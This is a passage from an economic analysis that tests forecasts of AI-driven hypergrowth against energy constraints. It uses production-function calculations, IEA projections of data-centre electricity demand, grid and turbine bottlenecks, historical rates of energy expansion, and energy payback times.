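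4. How fast does energy use per unit of GDP have to fall? Most forecasts don't give a figure, but a reader can work one out by dividing the growth of energy supply by the growth of output. If world energy supply keeps growing by 1.7 percent a year, world growth of 4.7 percent requires energy intensity to fall by 2.9 percent a year. Growth of 15 percent requires a fall of 12 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent a fall of 22 percent. Recent improvements have been between 1 and 2 percent a year. For a forecast about a single country, the calculation should use that country's own energy supply and allow for its imports.

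## Calculating the energy needed for a tenfold economy

Suppose world output rises tenfold in 15 years, or 16.6 percent a year. The table applies fixed proportions, substitution and the LINEX function to this case. Its figures are multiples of today's levels, and they are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. The first three rows calculate the energy needed for tenfold output, while the others calculate output from given inputs.

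| Approach | Other inputs | Energy | Output | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | – | Useful work 10, primary energy 10 | 10 | Output per unit of useful work can't rise |
| Fixed proportions, conversion efficiency doubles | – | Useful work 10, primary energy 5 | 10 | Machines improve much faster than before |
| Primary energy per unit of GDP falls 2% a year | – | Primary energy 7.4 | 10 | A trend from a slow-growing economy continues in a fast one |
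| Substitution elasticity of 1 | 10 | 1 | 8.9 | Energy's share of costs stays at 5% |
| Substitution elasticity of 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 6.9 | Energy is fairly hard to replace |
| Substitution elasticity of 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 | Energy is very hard to replace |
| Substitution elasticity of 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 6.1 | Energy supply can triple |
| LINEX, AI as capital | Capital 10, labour 1 | Useful work 1 | 1.3 | Extra machines get no extra power |
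| LINEX, AI as labour | Capital 10, labour 10 | Useful work 1 | 66 | AI workers need no extra power |

### From output to primary energy

Ayres and Warr write output as the product of three quantities:

Y = B × f × g

Here B is the exergy an economy takes in, f is the fraction of that exergy converted to useful work, and g is the economy's output per unit of useful work. For output to rise tenfold, the factors by which B, f and g change must multiply to ten.

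Under fixed proportions, g never changes, so useful work must rise tenfold. If conversion efficiency doubles from 16 to 32 percent, a fivefold rise in primary energy is enough. But to double in 15 years, efficiency would have to improve by 4.7 percent a year, compared with about 0.6 percent a year since 1971. If efficiency improves at the historical pace, primary energy would have to rise 9.1-fold. Even with perfect conversion, which is impossible, the world would need 1.6 times as much primary energy as today.

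The third row allows both f and g to improve without specifying how much each contributes. If primary energy per unit of GDP falls by 2 percent a year, after 15 years it is 0.98¹⁵, or 74 percent, of its present level. An economy ten times larger then needs 7.4 times as much energy. The 2 percent rate is slightly optimistic compared with the IEA's estimates of 1.8 percent for 2025, which would raise the requirement to 7.6 times, and about 1 percent for 2024, which would raise it to 8.6 times. If the whole world matched India's 4 percent, the economy would need 5.4 times as much energy.

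| Assumption | Primary energy after 15 years | Growth per year | Supply added in the final year, as a multiple of today's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, constant efficiency | 10 | 16.6% | 1.4 |
| Fixed proportions, efficiency up 0.6% a year | 9.1 | 15.9% | 1.3 |
| Primary energy per unit of GDP down 2% a year | 7.4 | 14.3% | 0.9 |
| Fixed proportions, efficiency doubles | 5 | 11.3% | 0.5 |

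If energy intensity fell by 2 percent a year, the world would have to add almost as much energy supply in the final year alone as it has in total today. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a conference paper, considers a similar growth rate, with AI raising growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year. Electricity use would then increase about eightfold in 15 years.

Growth would also be less even than these averages suggest. Moll and Imas point out that growth won't jump to a new rate immediately, so a slow start would require faster growth later. If output grew by 2 percent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow by almost 25 percent a year for the next ten to reach the same level. With intensity falling by 2 percent a year, energy supply would then have to grow by 22 percent a year for a decade. If output only doubled in 15 years, in line with Moll and Imas's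 baseline, energy supply would have to grow by just 2.6 percent a year.

Energy intensity could fall faster than 2 percent a year in a boom, because new machines usually waste less energy than old ones. Suppose capital grows as fast as output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. When output grows by 3 percent a year, about a third of all capital is less than five years old. At 16.6 percent growth, almost two thirds is, so the average machine would be much closer to the best available. But this only speeds up the adoption of existing designs, and further gains would require better ones. The construction needed for a boom would also use a lot of energy.

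Waste heat probably wouldn't prevent a single tenfold increase. Kümmel, Ayres and Lindenberger, in *Thermodynamic Laws, Economic Methods and the Productive Power of Energy*, put the world's waste heat at about 14 trillion watts. Ten times that would be about 0.08 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth. They note that local climates change where waste heat reaches a few tenths of a percent of sunlight. A second tenfold increase, after another 15 years, would take the whole planet past that level.

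### When other inputs can replace energy

Fixed proportions rule out replacing energy with anything else. To allow for some replacement, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Lindenberger and Kümmel (2011), in *Energy and the State of Nations*, give a version with capital, labour and energy as separate inputs. With capital and labour combined into a single input X, it becomes

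Y = [vE^(−ρ) + (1 − v)X^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ), where ρ = 1/σ − 1

Here E is energy, σ is the elasticity of substitution and v is energy's initial output elasticity. Economists usually assume that v equals energy's cost share, which is about 0.05. Output, E and X all start at 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function.

An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple, because ρ is then 1. If other inputs rise tenfold and energy stays fixed,

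Y = 1 / (0.05/1 + 0.95/10) = 1/0.145 = 6.9

With an elasticity of 1, output is 10^0.95, or 8.9. With an elasticity of 0.2, ρ is 4 and output is only 2.1. In that case, machines and workers are plentiful, and energy is almost the only limit on output.

When σ is below one, output has the same ceiling as in the weak-links argument, now multiplied by the energy supply:

E × (1/v)^(σ/(1−σ))

With energy fixed, output cannot exceed 20 times today's level when σ is 0.5, or 2.1 times when σ is 0.2. With σ at 0.2, the tenfold increase in other inputs already brings output close to that limit, and a hundredfold increase would add almost nothing. Tripling energy as well raises output from 2.1 to 6.1 times today's level. The gain is much smaller when energy is easier to replace, with output rising from 6.9 to 9.0 times when σ is 0.5 and from 8.9 to 9.4 times when σ is 1.

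None of these cases quite reaches tenfold output. The same formula gives the energy needed to reach it if we specify how much the other inputs grow.

| Growth in all other inputs | Energy needed if σ = 0.5 | Energy needed if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 12 times | 2.4 times | 5.5 times |
| 15 times | 1.4 times | 5.0 times |
| Unlimited | 0.5 times | 4.7 times |

If other inputs grow exactly tenfold, energy must too, because the function has constant returns to scale. But if they grow twelvefold and σ is 0.5, the economy needs only 2.4 times as much energy. With σ at 0.2, it needs at least 4.7 times as much, however much capital and labour are added, so energy supply would have to grow by at least 10.9 percent a year.

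Most published estimates lie between these two cases. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) puts the elasticity between energy and other inputs at 0.27 to 0.44. At these values, increasing other inputs tenfold while energy stays fixed would raise output to between 3.0 and 6.1 times today's level. However much the other inputs grew, output could not exceed 3.0 times today's level at the low end of the range or 10.5 times at the high end. Tenfold output on today's energy supply is therefore either impossible or, near the top of the range, would require a very large increase in the other inputs.

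The starting value of v matters as much as σ. With v at 0.4, in line with Ayres and Warr's fits, the three results for a fixed energy supply fall from 8.9, 6.9 and 2.1 times to 4.0, 2.2 and 1.3 times. A forecaster who assumes easy substitution can therefore still forecast slow growth by starting with a high elasticity for energy.

The formula also gives energy's output elasticity at any point, v(Y/E)^ρ, which by the cost-share theorem equals energy's share of costs. With energy fixed and other inputs up tenfold, the share stays at 5 percent when σ is 1 but rises to 34 percent when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.2, it reaches 99.8 percent, and workers and owners of other capital get almost nothing. Long before that, people would have an enormous incentive to build power stations and find ways to save energy. The result of 2.1 is therefore best read as an estimate of the output lost if energy supply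 fails to expand, and it is a poor prediction of what people would do.

The same calculation can include energy-saving technology if E stands for useful work, because doubling conversion efficiency then has the same effect as doubling primary energy. With doubled efficiency, an economy that needs three times the useful work would need only 1.5 times the primary energy. However, the 5 percent starting share is too low for useful work because it leaves out the cost of engines and furnaces.

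### The LINEX function outside its data

The LINEX function, which Ayres and Warr used for their fits, takes capital and labour as separate inputs, so using it requires deciding whether AI counts as capital or labour. The calculations below again use the illustrative values a = 0.15 and b = 3, and set today's inputs to 1.

If AI counts as capital, capital rises tenfold while labour and useful work stay the same:

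Y = exp[0.15 × (2 − 2/10)] = exp(0.27) = 1.3

Even unlimited capital would raise output by a factor of only 1.35. Kümmel and colleagues argue on physical grounds that engineers design each machine for a certain energy input, so ten times as many machines on the same power supply would mostly stand idle.

If AI counts as labour, capital and labour both rise tenfold:

Y = exp[0.15 × (2 − 11/10) + 0.45 × (10 − 1)] = exp(4.185) = 66

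Almost all of this comes from the last term, which depends on the ratio of labour to useful work. The elasticity of useful work is then

1 − 0.15 × (1/10) − 0.45 × 10 = −3.5

A 1 percent increase in useful work would therefore lower output by 3.5 percent. Cutting the energy supply would make the economy richer, and calculated output would rise without limit as useful work approached zero.

Lindenberger and Kümmel rule out such cases. They require all three elasticities to be non-negative, since nobody would keep adding an input that reduces output, and they note that this limits the possible combinations of inputs. For example, labour has to fall to zero if energy does, because people can't produce anything once the machines stop. The AI case breaks the limit well before the economy has grown tenfold. If capital and labour grow together while useful work stays fixed, the elasticity of useful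 work reaches zero when capital and labour are about 2.1 times their starting level and output is only 1.7 times its starting level.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. If capital and useful work have already tripled while labour, a and b are unchanged, multiplying capital and labour by ten raises output 4.4 times instead of 66 times, and the elasticity of useful work is still negative.

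Ayres and Warr fitted the function to US data from 1900 to 1998, a period in which useful work grew much faster than hours of labour. A sudden tenfold rise in labour relative to useful work would reverse that trend, so the fit provides no evidence about its effects. Even for the ordinary American economy, the fit has become less reliable since the 1970s.

Counting AI as labour also conflicts with the function's definitions. Kümmel and colleagues define routine labour as work that some combination of capital and energy can replace, so an AI system that takes over such work should count as more capital and energy use. They say only humans, not computers, can supply "creativity", such as ideas and inventions. That claim looks doubtful if an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, as Moll and Imas believe.

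A version closer to those definitions keeps human labour fixed and multiplies both capital and useful work by ten. Output then rises 7.6-fold, and all the elasticities stay positive. Because the workforce hasn't grown, capital and useful work would have to rise 13.2-fold for output to rise tenfold. On this reading, useful work has to grow by 18.8 percent a year, faster than output.

This version at least extends a historical trend, but it still assumes that a and b stay constant. Lindenberger and Kümmel expect them to change with new technology or when heavy industry moves abroad, and better energy efficiency lowers b. An AI boom would probably change both, by amounts that past data can't show. The LINEX results for a tenfold economy can help find contradictions in a scenario, but they can't show how much energy it would need.

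### A digital boom and a physical boom

The calculations so far treat output as a single product. A boom in software, medicine and design would need a different amount of energy from a boom in houses, cars and roads.

For the digital part, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, use a simple equation:

electricity for AI = computation × electricity per computation

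Researchers added an AI sector to a model of the US energy system. Assuming chips did not become more efficient, AI data centres used about 420 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2030 and 830 by 2050, roughly a tenth of all US electricity that year. More efficient chips reduced demand a lot. Higher prices had little effect, and varying how strongly customers respond to them changed electricity use by no more than 5 percent.

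Income had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues assume that when income rises by 1 percent, demand for computation rises by 2.5 percent in their central case and 3.5 percent in their highest. Their scenarios don't include growth close to tenfold, but extending these assumptions that far shows how sensitive the result is to them. If income rose tenfold and prices didn't change, demand for computation would rise 316-fold (10^2.5) in the central case and about 3,160-fold (10^3.5) in the highest.

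Suppose that today's economy uses 100 units of primary energy, 1 of them for computing. That is a generous share for computing, since data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and electricity is only part of total energy. If the rest of the economy doubles in size while its energy intensity falls by 2 percent a year, it will need about 146 units. The table adds the energy for computing to this and gives the total as a multiple of today's energy use.

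| Growth in computation | Chip efficiency rises 30% a year | Chip efficiency rises 180% a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 316-fold | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 3,160-fold | 2.1 times | 8.2 times |

A digital boom could therefore need 1.5 times as much energy as today or more than the 7.4 times calculated for the whole economy, depending on how fast chips become more efficient. The 30 percent rate matches recent experience, according to Kim and colleagues, but 15 more years of it would make chips about 50 times as efficient. They treat a slightly faster rate, lasting only until 2035, as a stress test because it led to implausibly low electricity use. The slower rate comes from their cautious scenario.

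The low figures also depend on whether a digital boom can raise GDP tenfold. Suppose people spend half their money on physical things, which double in quantity, and half on services that AI can expand without limit. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, output can rise at most fourfold, because people still want more houses and travel however good their software becomes. Tenfold output would then require at least five times as many physical things. If energy intensity fell 2 percent a year, these alone would need about 3.7 times today's energy. If the elasticity is 1, output can rise tenfold with only twice as many physical things, provided AI services grow 50-fold. Moll and Imas doubt that people would keep spending so heavily on what AI has automated, which in this example means doubting the higher elasticity.

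In a mainly physical boom, robots build ten times as many of the things people already buy. The energy requirement is then close to the 7.4 to 10 times in the first table, and it could be higher for a while because fast growth takes so much construction. Building more robots takes more steel, and making more steel takes more furnaces and power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes this whole supply chain by using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

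Growth of 16.6 percent a year would require people to invest roughly 54 percent of output, compared with 20 percent for growth of 3 percent. This uses the figures from the AK example, 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital and 5 percent wear, so the share invested is (0.166 + 0.05)/0.4. More than half of the economy would go to making machines, buildings and power stations, which generally takes more energy per dollar than serving meals or teaching. That share could be lower, because some of the investment would be software and chips, and robots might use factories more intensively than people do. But unless methods improved quickly, a physical boom would need most of its extra energy while people were still building the equipment to supply it.

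## Checking a forecast against energy supply in the next ten years

Reports often merge two separate energy limits that could hold back AI-driven growth. Data centres need electricity to run AI, so a shortage would slow the spread of AI. A much larger economy would also need energy for its factories, vehicles and buildings, even if data centres had all the electricity they needed.

Data centres use about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity makes up 23 percent of delivered energy (Das, 2026, *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*), so data centres account for only about 0.4 percent of delivered energy. If they doubled their use, the world total would hardly change. Solving their power problems would therefore do very little to supply an economy ten times larger, which might need seven times as much energy as today.

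### Electricity for data centres

The table gives estimates and projections from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, central case | 416 | 485 | 945 | 1,193 |
| World, faster AI adoption | – | – | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| World, more efficient AI | – | – | 868 | 1,013 |
| World, slower AI adoption | – | – | 833 | 942 |
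| United States, central case | 183 | 224 | 426 | – |
| China, central case | 102 | 117 | 277 | – |

In the central case, data centres use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. The share is much higher in the United States, which uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year. Data centres use about 5 percent of that now and would use about 9 percent in 2030 if total US consumption grew by 2 percent a year. They would account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity use up to 2030, compared with slightly less than a tenth worldwide.

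The IEA calculates these figures from how many servers manufacturers ship, how much power each server draws, how heavily owners use them, and how much extra power cooling takes. Industry projections of shipments extend about five years ahead, so the 2030 figures have a firmer basis than those for 2035, which the IEA calls exploratory. Other forecasters expect faster growth. Goldman Sachs, for example, forecasts that data centres' power demand will grow by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030, according to *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026). In its central case, the IEA projects growth of 95 percent.

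The IEA finds that leading AI chips do 30 to 40 percent more computation per watt each year. If the efficiency of all chips in use improved by 35 percent a year, total computation in the central case would be almost nine times as high in 2030 as in 2025. Better software would do more with the same computation. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer, so the number of finished tasks won't necessarily grow in proportion to computation.

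### What delays new data centres

Connecting to the grid is often the longest wait. Before approving a large new customer, the grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the load and what upgrades are needed. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years in many places. New power stations also need connections, and they face long waits too. In the United States, about 2,600 gigawatts (GW) of proposed generation and storage are waiting for a connection, Mills reports, and the median project takes about five years from application to operation.

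These queues are a poor guide to future demand, because developers apply for far more than they will build. In Texas, requests from large customers, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The Texas queue is slightly larger than the data-centre capacity the IEA expects worldwide in 2030. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* puts the needs of 140 proposed British data centres at 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

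Gas turbines now take around five years to arrive, and transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take two to three. Turbine manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025 and made up just over 40 percent of the market, which implies total orders of about 130 GW, more than two years' production. Data centres are only part of the reason. About a tenth of the American orders were for turbines to power them directly, although utilities in states with many data centres ordered another 24 GW.

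Delays from permits are harder to measure, because they vary from place to place and overlap with the wait for a connection. Local opposition can stop a project altogether. The IEA cites a count of 20 American projects, worth 98 billion dollars, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Goldman counts 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed in 2026, up to October, 76 of them because of local opposition. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) describes the conflict in July 2026, when New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Building in remote places might avoid some of this, but few developers do so. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), looks at 21 large AI data centres that American developers are now building. All but two are no more than 65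 km from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants.

### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power stations. Kauf puts the American pipeline of such projects at 47 GW, and the IEA's satellite tracking shows that construction has started on about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of this capacity worldwide by 2030. In the United States, on-site power would then cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in data-centre capacity.

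On-site power is expensive partly because data centres need spare turbines to make it reliable. A gas turbine is available 85 to 95 percent of the time, while data centres typically aim for at least 99.999 percent, so an owner needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to guarantee 1 GW. On-site power costs about 180 to 220 dollars per megawatt-hour with less reliable turbines, and even with very reliable ones it costs more than grid power in much of the United States. In some states, large industrial customers pay as little as 60 dollars per megawatt-hour for grid power.

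AI also causes sudden jumps in electricity demand. The IEA describes a group of servers whose load rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, whereas a typical small gas turbine needs about five minutes to start and reach full output. Data center owners use batteries to cover the difference. On-site generation may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection, because its builders also have to wait for turbines.

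Technology companies also sign long-term contracts for wind, solar and nuclear power. By the end of 2025, they had signed contracts for 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new kind of nuclear plant that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The IEA doesn't expect the first of these reactors until around 2030, so they can't relieve the present shortage.

### Whether power will remain a limit on AI

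Jason Tofsky of Goldman Sachs wrote in the bank's October 2026 report that "power is probably the forever bottleneck". The argument is that companies can design new models and chips much faster than anyone can build power lines. If a company's need for power doubles every few years and a grid connection takes five years, the company has to apply long before it knows how much power it will need, and each new connection may be too small by the time it is ready.

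The opposing view is that electricity is a modest part of the cost of AI, so AI companies can outbid other customers. The IEA's cost figures support this. An advanced AI data centre costs 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, including its computers. If the centre and its computers last five years on average, the owner spends about 9,000 dollars a year per kilowatt before buying any electricity. At a 70 percent load, a year's electricity costs about 370 dollars at the cheapest grid price and about 1,200 dollars at 200 dollars per megawatt-hour. Paying more than three times as much for power raises the total cost by only about 9 percent. Leaving finished equipment idle for a year would cost far more than the extra spending on power, which is why developers accept expensive on-site power.

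Data centre owners also have plenty of electricity to bid for. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the IEA's forecast that the world will add about 1,100 TWh of electricity use every year. Data centres need less than a tenth of that. But bidding more doesn't provide the power lines to deliver the electricity, and regulators rarely let one customer buy another's place in the queue for a grid connection. Residents who expect higher bills can also block a project, however much its owner would pay.

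Share prices provide some indirect evidence of whether investors expect electricity to be scarce. Between December 2022 and January 2026, the market value of American utilities rose by about 38 percent in areas with many data centres and by 17 percent elsewhere, while the S&P 500 index rose by more than 70 percent. Makers of gas turbines and grid equipment did far better than the utilities. Investors seem to expect a shortage of equipment, which manufacturers can eventually relieve by expanding, more than a lasting shortage of electricity. This evidence is imperfect because regulators limit what many utilities can earn from scarcity.

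Suppliers have begun to respond. Turbine makers are expanding, and spending on grids will approach 550 billion dollars in 2026, nearly 20 percent more than the year before, according to National Sustainability News' *Energy investment to reach $3.4tr*. Memory for AI chips is also a constraint, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Money could be another. *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026) discusses a scenario in which the United States builds 188 GW of data centres by 2032, at an average cost of 3.2 percent of GDP. Greenstein thinks half that spending is plausible.

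There is strong evidence that the power supply for data centres will be a serious bottleneck until about 2030, but far too little to conclude that it will be a permanent one. Anyone forecasting that AI will transform the economy by 2029 has to explain where the data centres will get their power. For a forecast about 2036, powering data centres is a much smaller problem than supplying the energy the rest of the economy would need.

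### What the IEA expects from AI-driven growth

The world uses roughly 650 exajoules (EJ) of primary energy a year, more than 300 times the electricity that data centres use (1 EJ is 278 TWh). Energy demand has grown by 1.9 percent a year since 2000, according to the IEA, while GDP has grown by 3.3 percent, so energy intensity has fallen by about 1.4 percent a year. Energy use grew more slowly in 2025, by 1.3 to 1.7 percent.

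The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand. With electricity demand growing by 3.6 percent a year, total energy demand would grow by no more than about 1.4 percent. Using the electricity figure for all energy would make a fast-growing economy look much easier to supply than it is.

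The IEA's 2026 report also estimates how AI-driven growth would affect energy use, drawing on work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's economists start with experiments on how much AI speeds up particular tasks. From these they estimate the effect on each industry's productivity, given the jobs people do in each country, and then trace the effects through supply chains and trade. In their scenarios, AI makes world GDP 1.3 to 3.8 percent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be.

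The IEA then put this extra GDP into its energy models for each major economy. World energy demand in 2035 was 0.9 to 2.6 percent (6 to 19 EJ) higher as a result. (The agency's online summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 1 to 4 percent.) Each extra percent of GDP thus raises energy demand by about 0.7 percent. The ratio is below one mainly because the gains are largest in office-based services and in rich countries, where energy use responds less to income.

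This is good evidence that a modest AI boom wouldn't strain the world's energy supply. It is weak evidence about a large boom, because even the high case adds only about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over ten years, and a boom in which robots build houses and factories would raise different kinds of output. The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI, such as better control of industrial processes, could save around 14 EJ by 2035 if firms adopted them widely. It doesn't combine these savings with the extra demand because both are so uncertain.

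The agency's main forecasts assume no such boom. In *IEA*, an article on the latest *World Energy Outlook*, Evans (2026) reports that renewables become the largest energy source only in the early 2040s. The forecasts changed little from the previous year's, even though the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. This year's *Outlook* focuses on "useful energy", which, unlike useful work, counts heating and cooling at their full energy value. Cooling accounts for 40 percent of the expected growth in useful energy over the next decade.

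### How fast people have expanded energy supply

Past booms are a better guide than current growth rates to how fast producers can increase energy supply. World primary energy use grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War, reaching about 5 percent a year between 1965 and 1973, when oil was cheap.

China has expanded its electricity supply faster than any other large economy in recent decades. It generated about 1,360 TWh in 2000, 4,200 TWh in 2010 and 10,000 TWh in 2024. Generation grew 12 percent a year in the first decade and a little over 6 percent a year afterwards. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts the country's electricity growth at 5.2 percent in 2025. That is about 500 TWh, slightly more than all the world's data centres use in a year.

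China's primary energy use grew about 9 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, more slowly than its electricity use. GDP grew a little over 10 percent a year, so energy intensity fell by only about 1 percent a year. China was building cities and heavy industry, which makes it a fair model for a physical boom, but it could import fuel and equipment from the rest of the world.

Solar power has grown faster still. Installers added about 40 GW of panels in 2014 and nearly 600 GW in 2024, and solar generation rose about tenfold over the same decade, or 26 percent a year. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that wind and solar supplied nearly 15 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Solar supplied a little under half of that. It still supplies only 1 to 2 percent of all primary energy, or 3 to 4 percent if statisticians count the fuel that a power station would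 have burned to generate the same electricity.

Solar now supplies roughly 10 EJ a year, so another tenfold rise in ten years would add 90 EJ. That would increase the world's primary energy by about 14 percent, or 1.3 percent a year. If the added solar is measured by the fuel it could replace, the increase would be about a third, or 3 percent a year. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* gives a much lower forecast, with all renewables together adding about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030, which is less than 4 EJ.

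American industry also expanded very fast during the Second World War. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, and electricity generation rose by more than half over those four years. Primary energy use rose by only about 30 percent between 1940 and 1945, or 5 percent a year. Real GDP rose by about 75 percent over the same five years, so energy intensity fell by almost 6 percent a year.

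That is far faster than any recent improvement, but it would be hard to repeat for a decade. The United States entered the war with millions unemployed and many factories underused. The government rationed petrol and stopped the production of private cars. Much of the extra output was weapons, and output fell sharply when the war ended.

### What these records would support

If energy supply grows at rate e and energy intensity falls at rate i, output can grow at

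(1 + e)/(1 − i) − 1

The table applies this to the records, with intensity falling by 1 or 2 percent a year, the range of recent experience.

| Pace of growth in energy supply | Energy growth per year | Output growth per year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 1.7% | 2.7–3.8% | 1.3–1.4 times |
| World, 1965–1973, or wartime United States | 5% | 6.1–7.1% | 1.8–2.0 times |
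| China's primary energy, 2000–2010 | 9% | 10.1–11.2% | 2.6–2.9 times |
| China's electricity, 2000–2010 | 12% | 13.1–14.3% | 3.4–3.8 times |

World economic growth of 3 or 4 percent a year does not require unusual growth in energy supply. Doubling output in 15 years requires energy supply to grow by 2.6 to 3.7 percent a year, which is well above the present rate but below the rate in the 1960s. Economic growth of 6 or 7 percent a year would require the world to match its record growth in energy supply for a full decade. Growth of 10 or 11 percent would require energy supply worldwide to grow as fast as it did in China.

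The wait for equipment makes the higher rates harder to reach by 2036. Suppose energy supply keeps growing by 1.7 percent a year for five years, while manufacturers expand and builders work through the queues, and then grows by 9 percent a year for another five. Energy growth would average 5.3 percent a year over the decade, enough to support output growth of about 6 or 7 percent a year.

A forecast of 15 percent annual economic growth is out of line with the historical records of both energy supply and energy intensity. If intensity fell by 1.5 percent a year, energy supply would have to grow by about 13 percent a year, which is faster than even China's electricity supply grew. If the world's energy supply grew as fast as China's did, intensity would still have to fall by about 5 percent a year for ten years. The American wartime decline was close to that rate but lasted five years. Applying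 the IEA's ratio of 0.7 to economic growth above the usual 3 percent lowers the required growth in energy supply to 9 or 10 percent a year, but that ratio comes from a boom in services.

Growth of 30 percent a year would require total energy supply to grow by about 28 percent a year, slightly faster than solar power grew from a tiny base. No country has expanded its total energy supply at close to that pace for a decade. Such a forecast depends on automated industry building energy equipment much faster than people do now, output needing far less energy, or both.

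## Checking whether automated industry could expand its own energy supply

Energy supply has grown only as fast as people could drill wells, build power stations and install solar panels. If robots did that work, and the panels they built powered more robots, supply could grow much faster than it ever has and would no longer be a fixed limit on economic growth. Energy would still restrict growth, though, because building energy equipment takes energy.

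### Energy payback time

Suppose a fleet of solar panels produces E units of energy a year, and building enough panels for one more unit a year takes T units of energy. The energy payback time is then T years. If all the energy goes into building more panels, supply rises by E/T units a year, so

maximum growth rate = 1/T

Because this rate compounds continuously, the fleet doubles in 0.69 × T years, where T is the payback time in years and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a payback time of one year, the fleet could double in about eight months.

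People also need energy for other things, and panels wear out. If a fraction s of the energy goes into new panels and a fraction d of the fleet wears out each year, the fleet grows at a yearly rate of s/T − d, where T is the energy payback time in years. Estimates of T for today's large solar farms range from about 1 to 1.6 years. The table shows what share of its energy a solar-powered economy would have to use for building panels if 4 percent of them wore out each year.

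| Growth in energy supply per year | Payback time of 1 year | Payback time of 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the world in 2025) | 6% | 9% |
| 14.3% (tenfold output in 15 years, energy intensity falling 2% a year) | 17% | 28% |
| 30% | 30% | 48% |

An economy that grew tenfold in 15 years would therefore have to use between a sixth and about a quarter of its energy to expand its energy supply, which would be demanding but possible.

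Most of the older literature uses energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy used to obtain it. For questions about rapid growth, a more informative measure is energy payback time, which is how long a source takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. A solar farm with a payback time of one year and a life of 25 years has an EROI of 25. A dam with a payback time of four years and a life of 100 years has the same EROI, but an economy that relied on such dams could grow only a quarter as fast.

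### Lemoine's four kinds of energy

The payback bound leaves out workers, machines and land. Lemoine includes them in a standard growth model and finds that whether energy could keep an economy growing without any improvement in technology depends on how people obtain the energy.

| Kind of energy | Example | What holds it back | Output per person without better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested | Firewood, crops | The amount of land is fixed | Falls as population grows |
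| Mined | Coal | Mines need workers as long as they operate | Stays constant |
| Tapped | Oil, gas | New wells need deposits, workers and energy | Stays constant, or falls if wells yield too little |
| Manufactured | Solar panels | Panel factories may need workers | Can rise |

When energy is harvested from land, a growing population has to share the same amount of land. If the elasticity of output with respect to energy is 0.5, the elasticity of energy with respect to land is 0.4, and population grows by 1 percent a year, technology must improve by 0.2 percent a year to keep output per person from falling. Coal removes this problem because Lemoine assumes it is abundant, so twice as many miners with twice as many machines can work twice as many mines. But energy supply still can't grow faster than the workforce for long.

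A flowing oil well and an installed solar panel both need little work. But drillers have to find oil deposits, while factories can make panels from common materials. If those factories need workers, though, the workforce limits solar power too. Energy could fuel lasting growth if it could easily replace workers and machines in making panels, with an elasticity of substitution above one. That looks doubtful, because most estimates of the elasticity between energy and other inputs are well below one.

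Robots offer a more plausible route. In Lemoine's version, robots use energy to make both panels and more robots. If both processes are productive enough, panels and robots multiply together without a shortage of workers.

Lemoine defines EROI for a whole economy at one moment:

EROI = 1 + (yearly rise in energy supply / energy spent on expanding supply)

If an economy produces 100 units of energy a year, uses 10 for expansion and gains 5 units of annual supply, its EROI is 1.5. To have energy left for producing anything else, an economy needs an EROI greater than 1 plus the growth rate of its energy supply. If population grows by 1 percent a year and energy per person stays constant, EROI must exceed 1.01. Other researchers have proposed minimums between about 1 and 15 for sustaining a modern society, but they mostly count energy over a source's lifetime, so their figures aren't comparable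 with Lemoine's.

EROI is also a poor warning sign in this model. In one simulation, it falls to about 1.05 while solar energy becomes abundant, because the economy is using a lot of energy to build new panels. In another, it stays above the threshold while an oil-based economy slowly declines.

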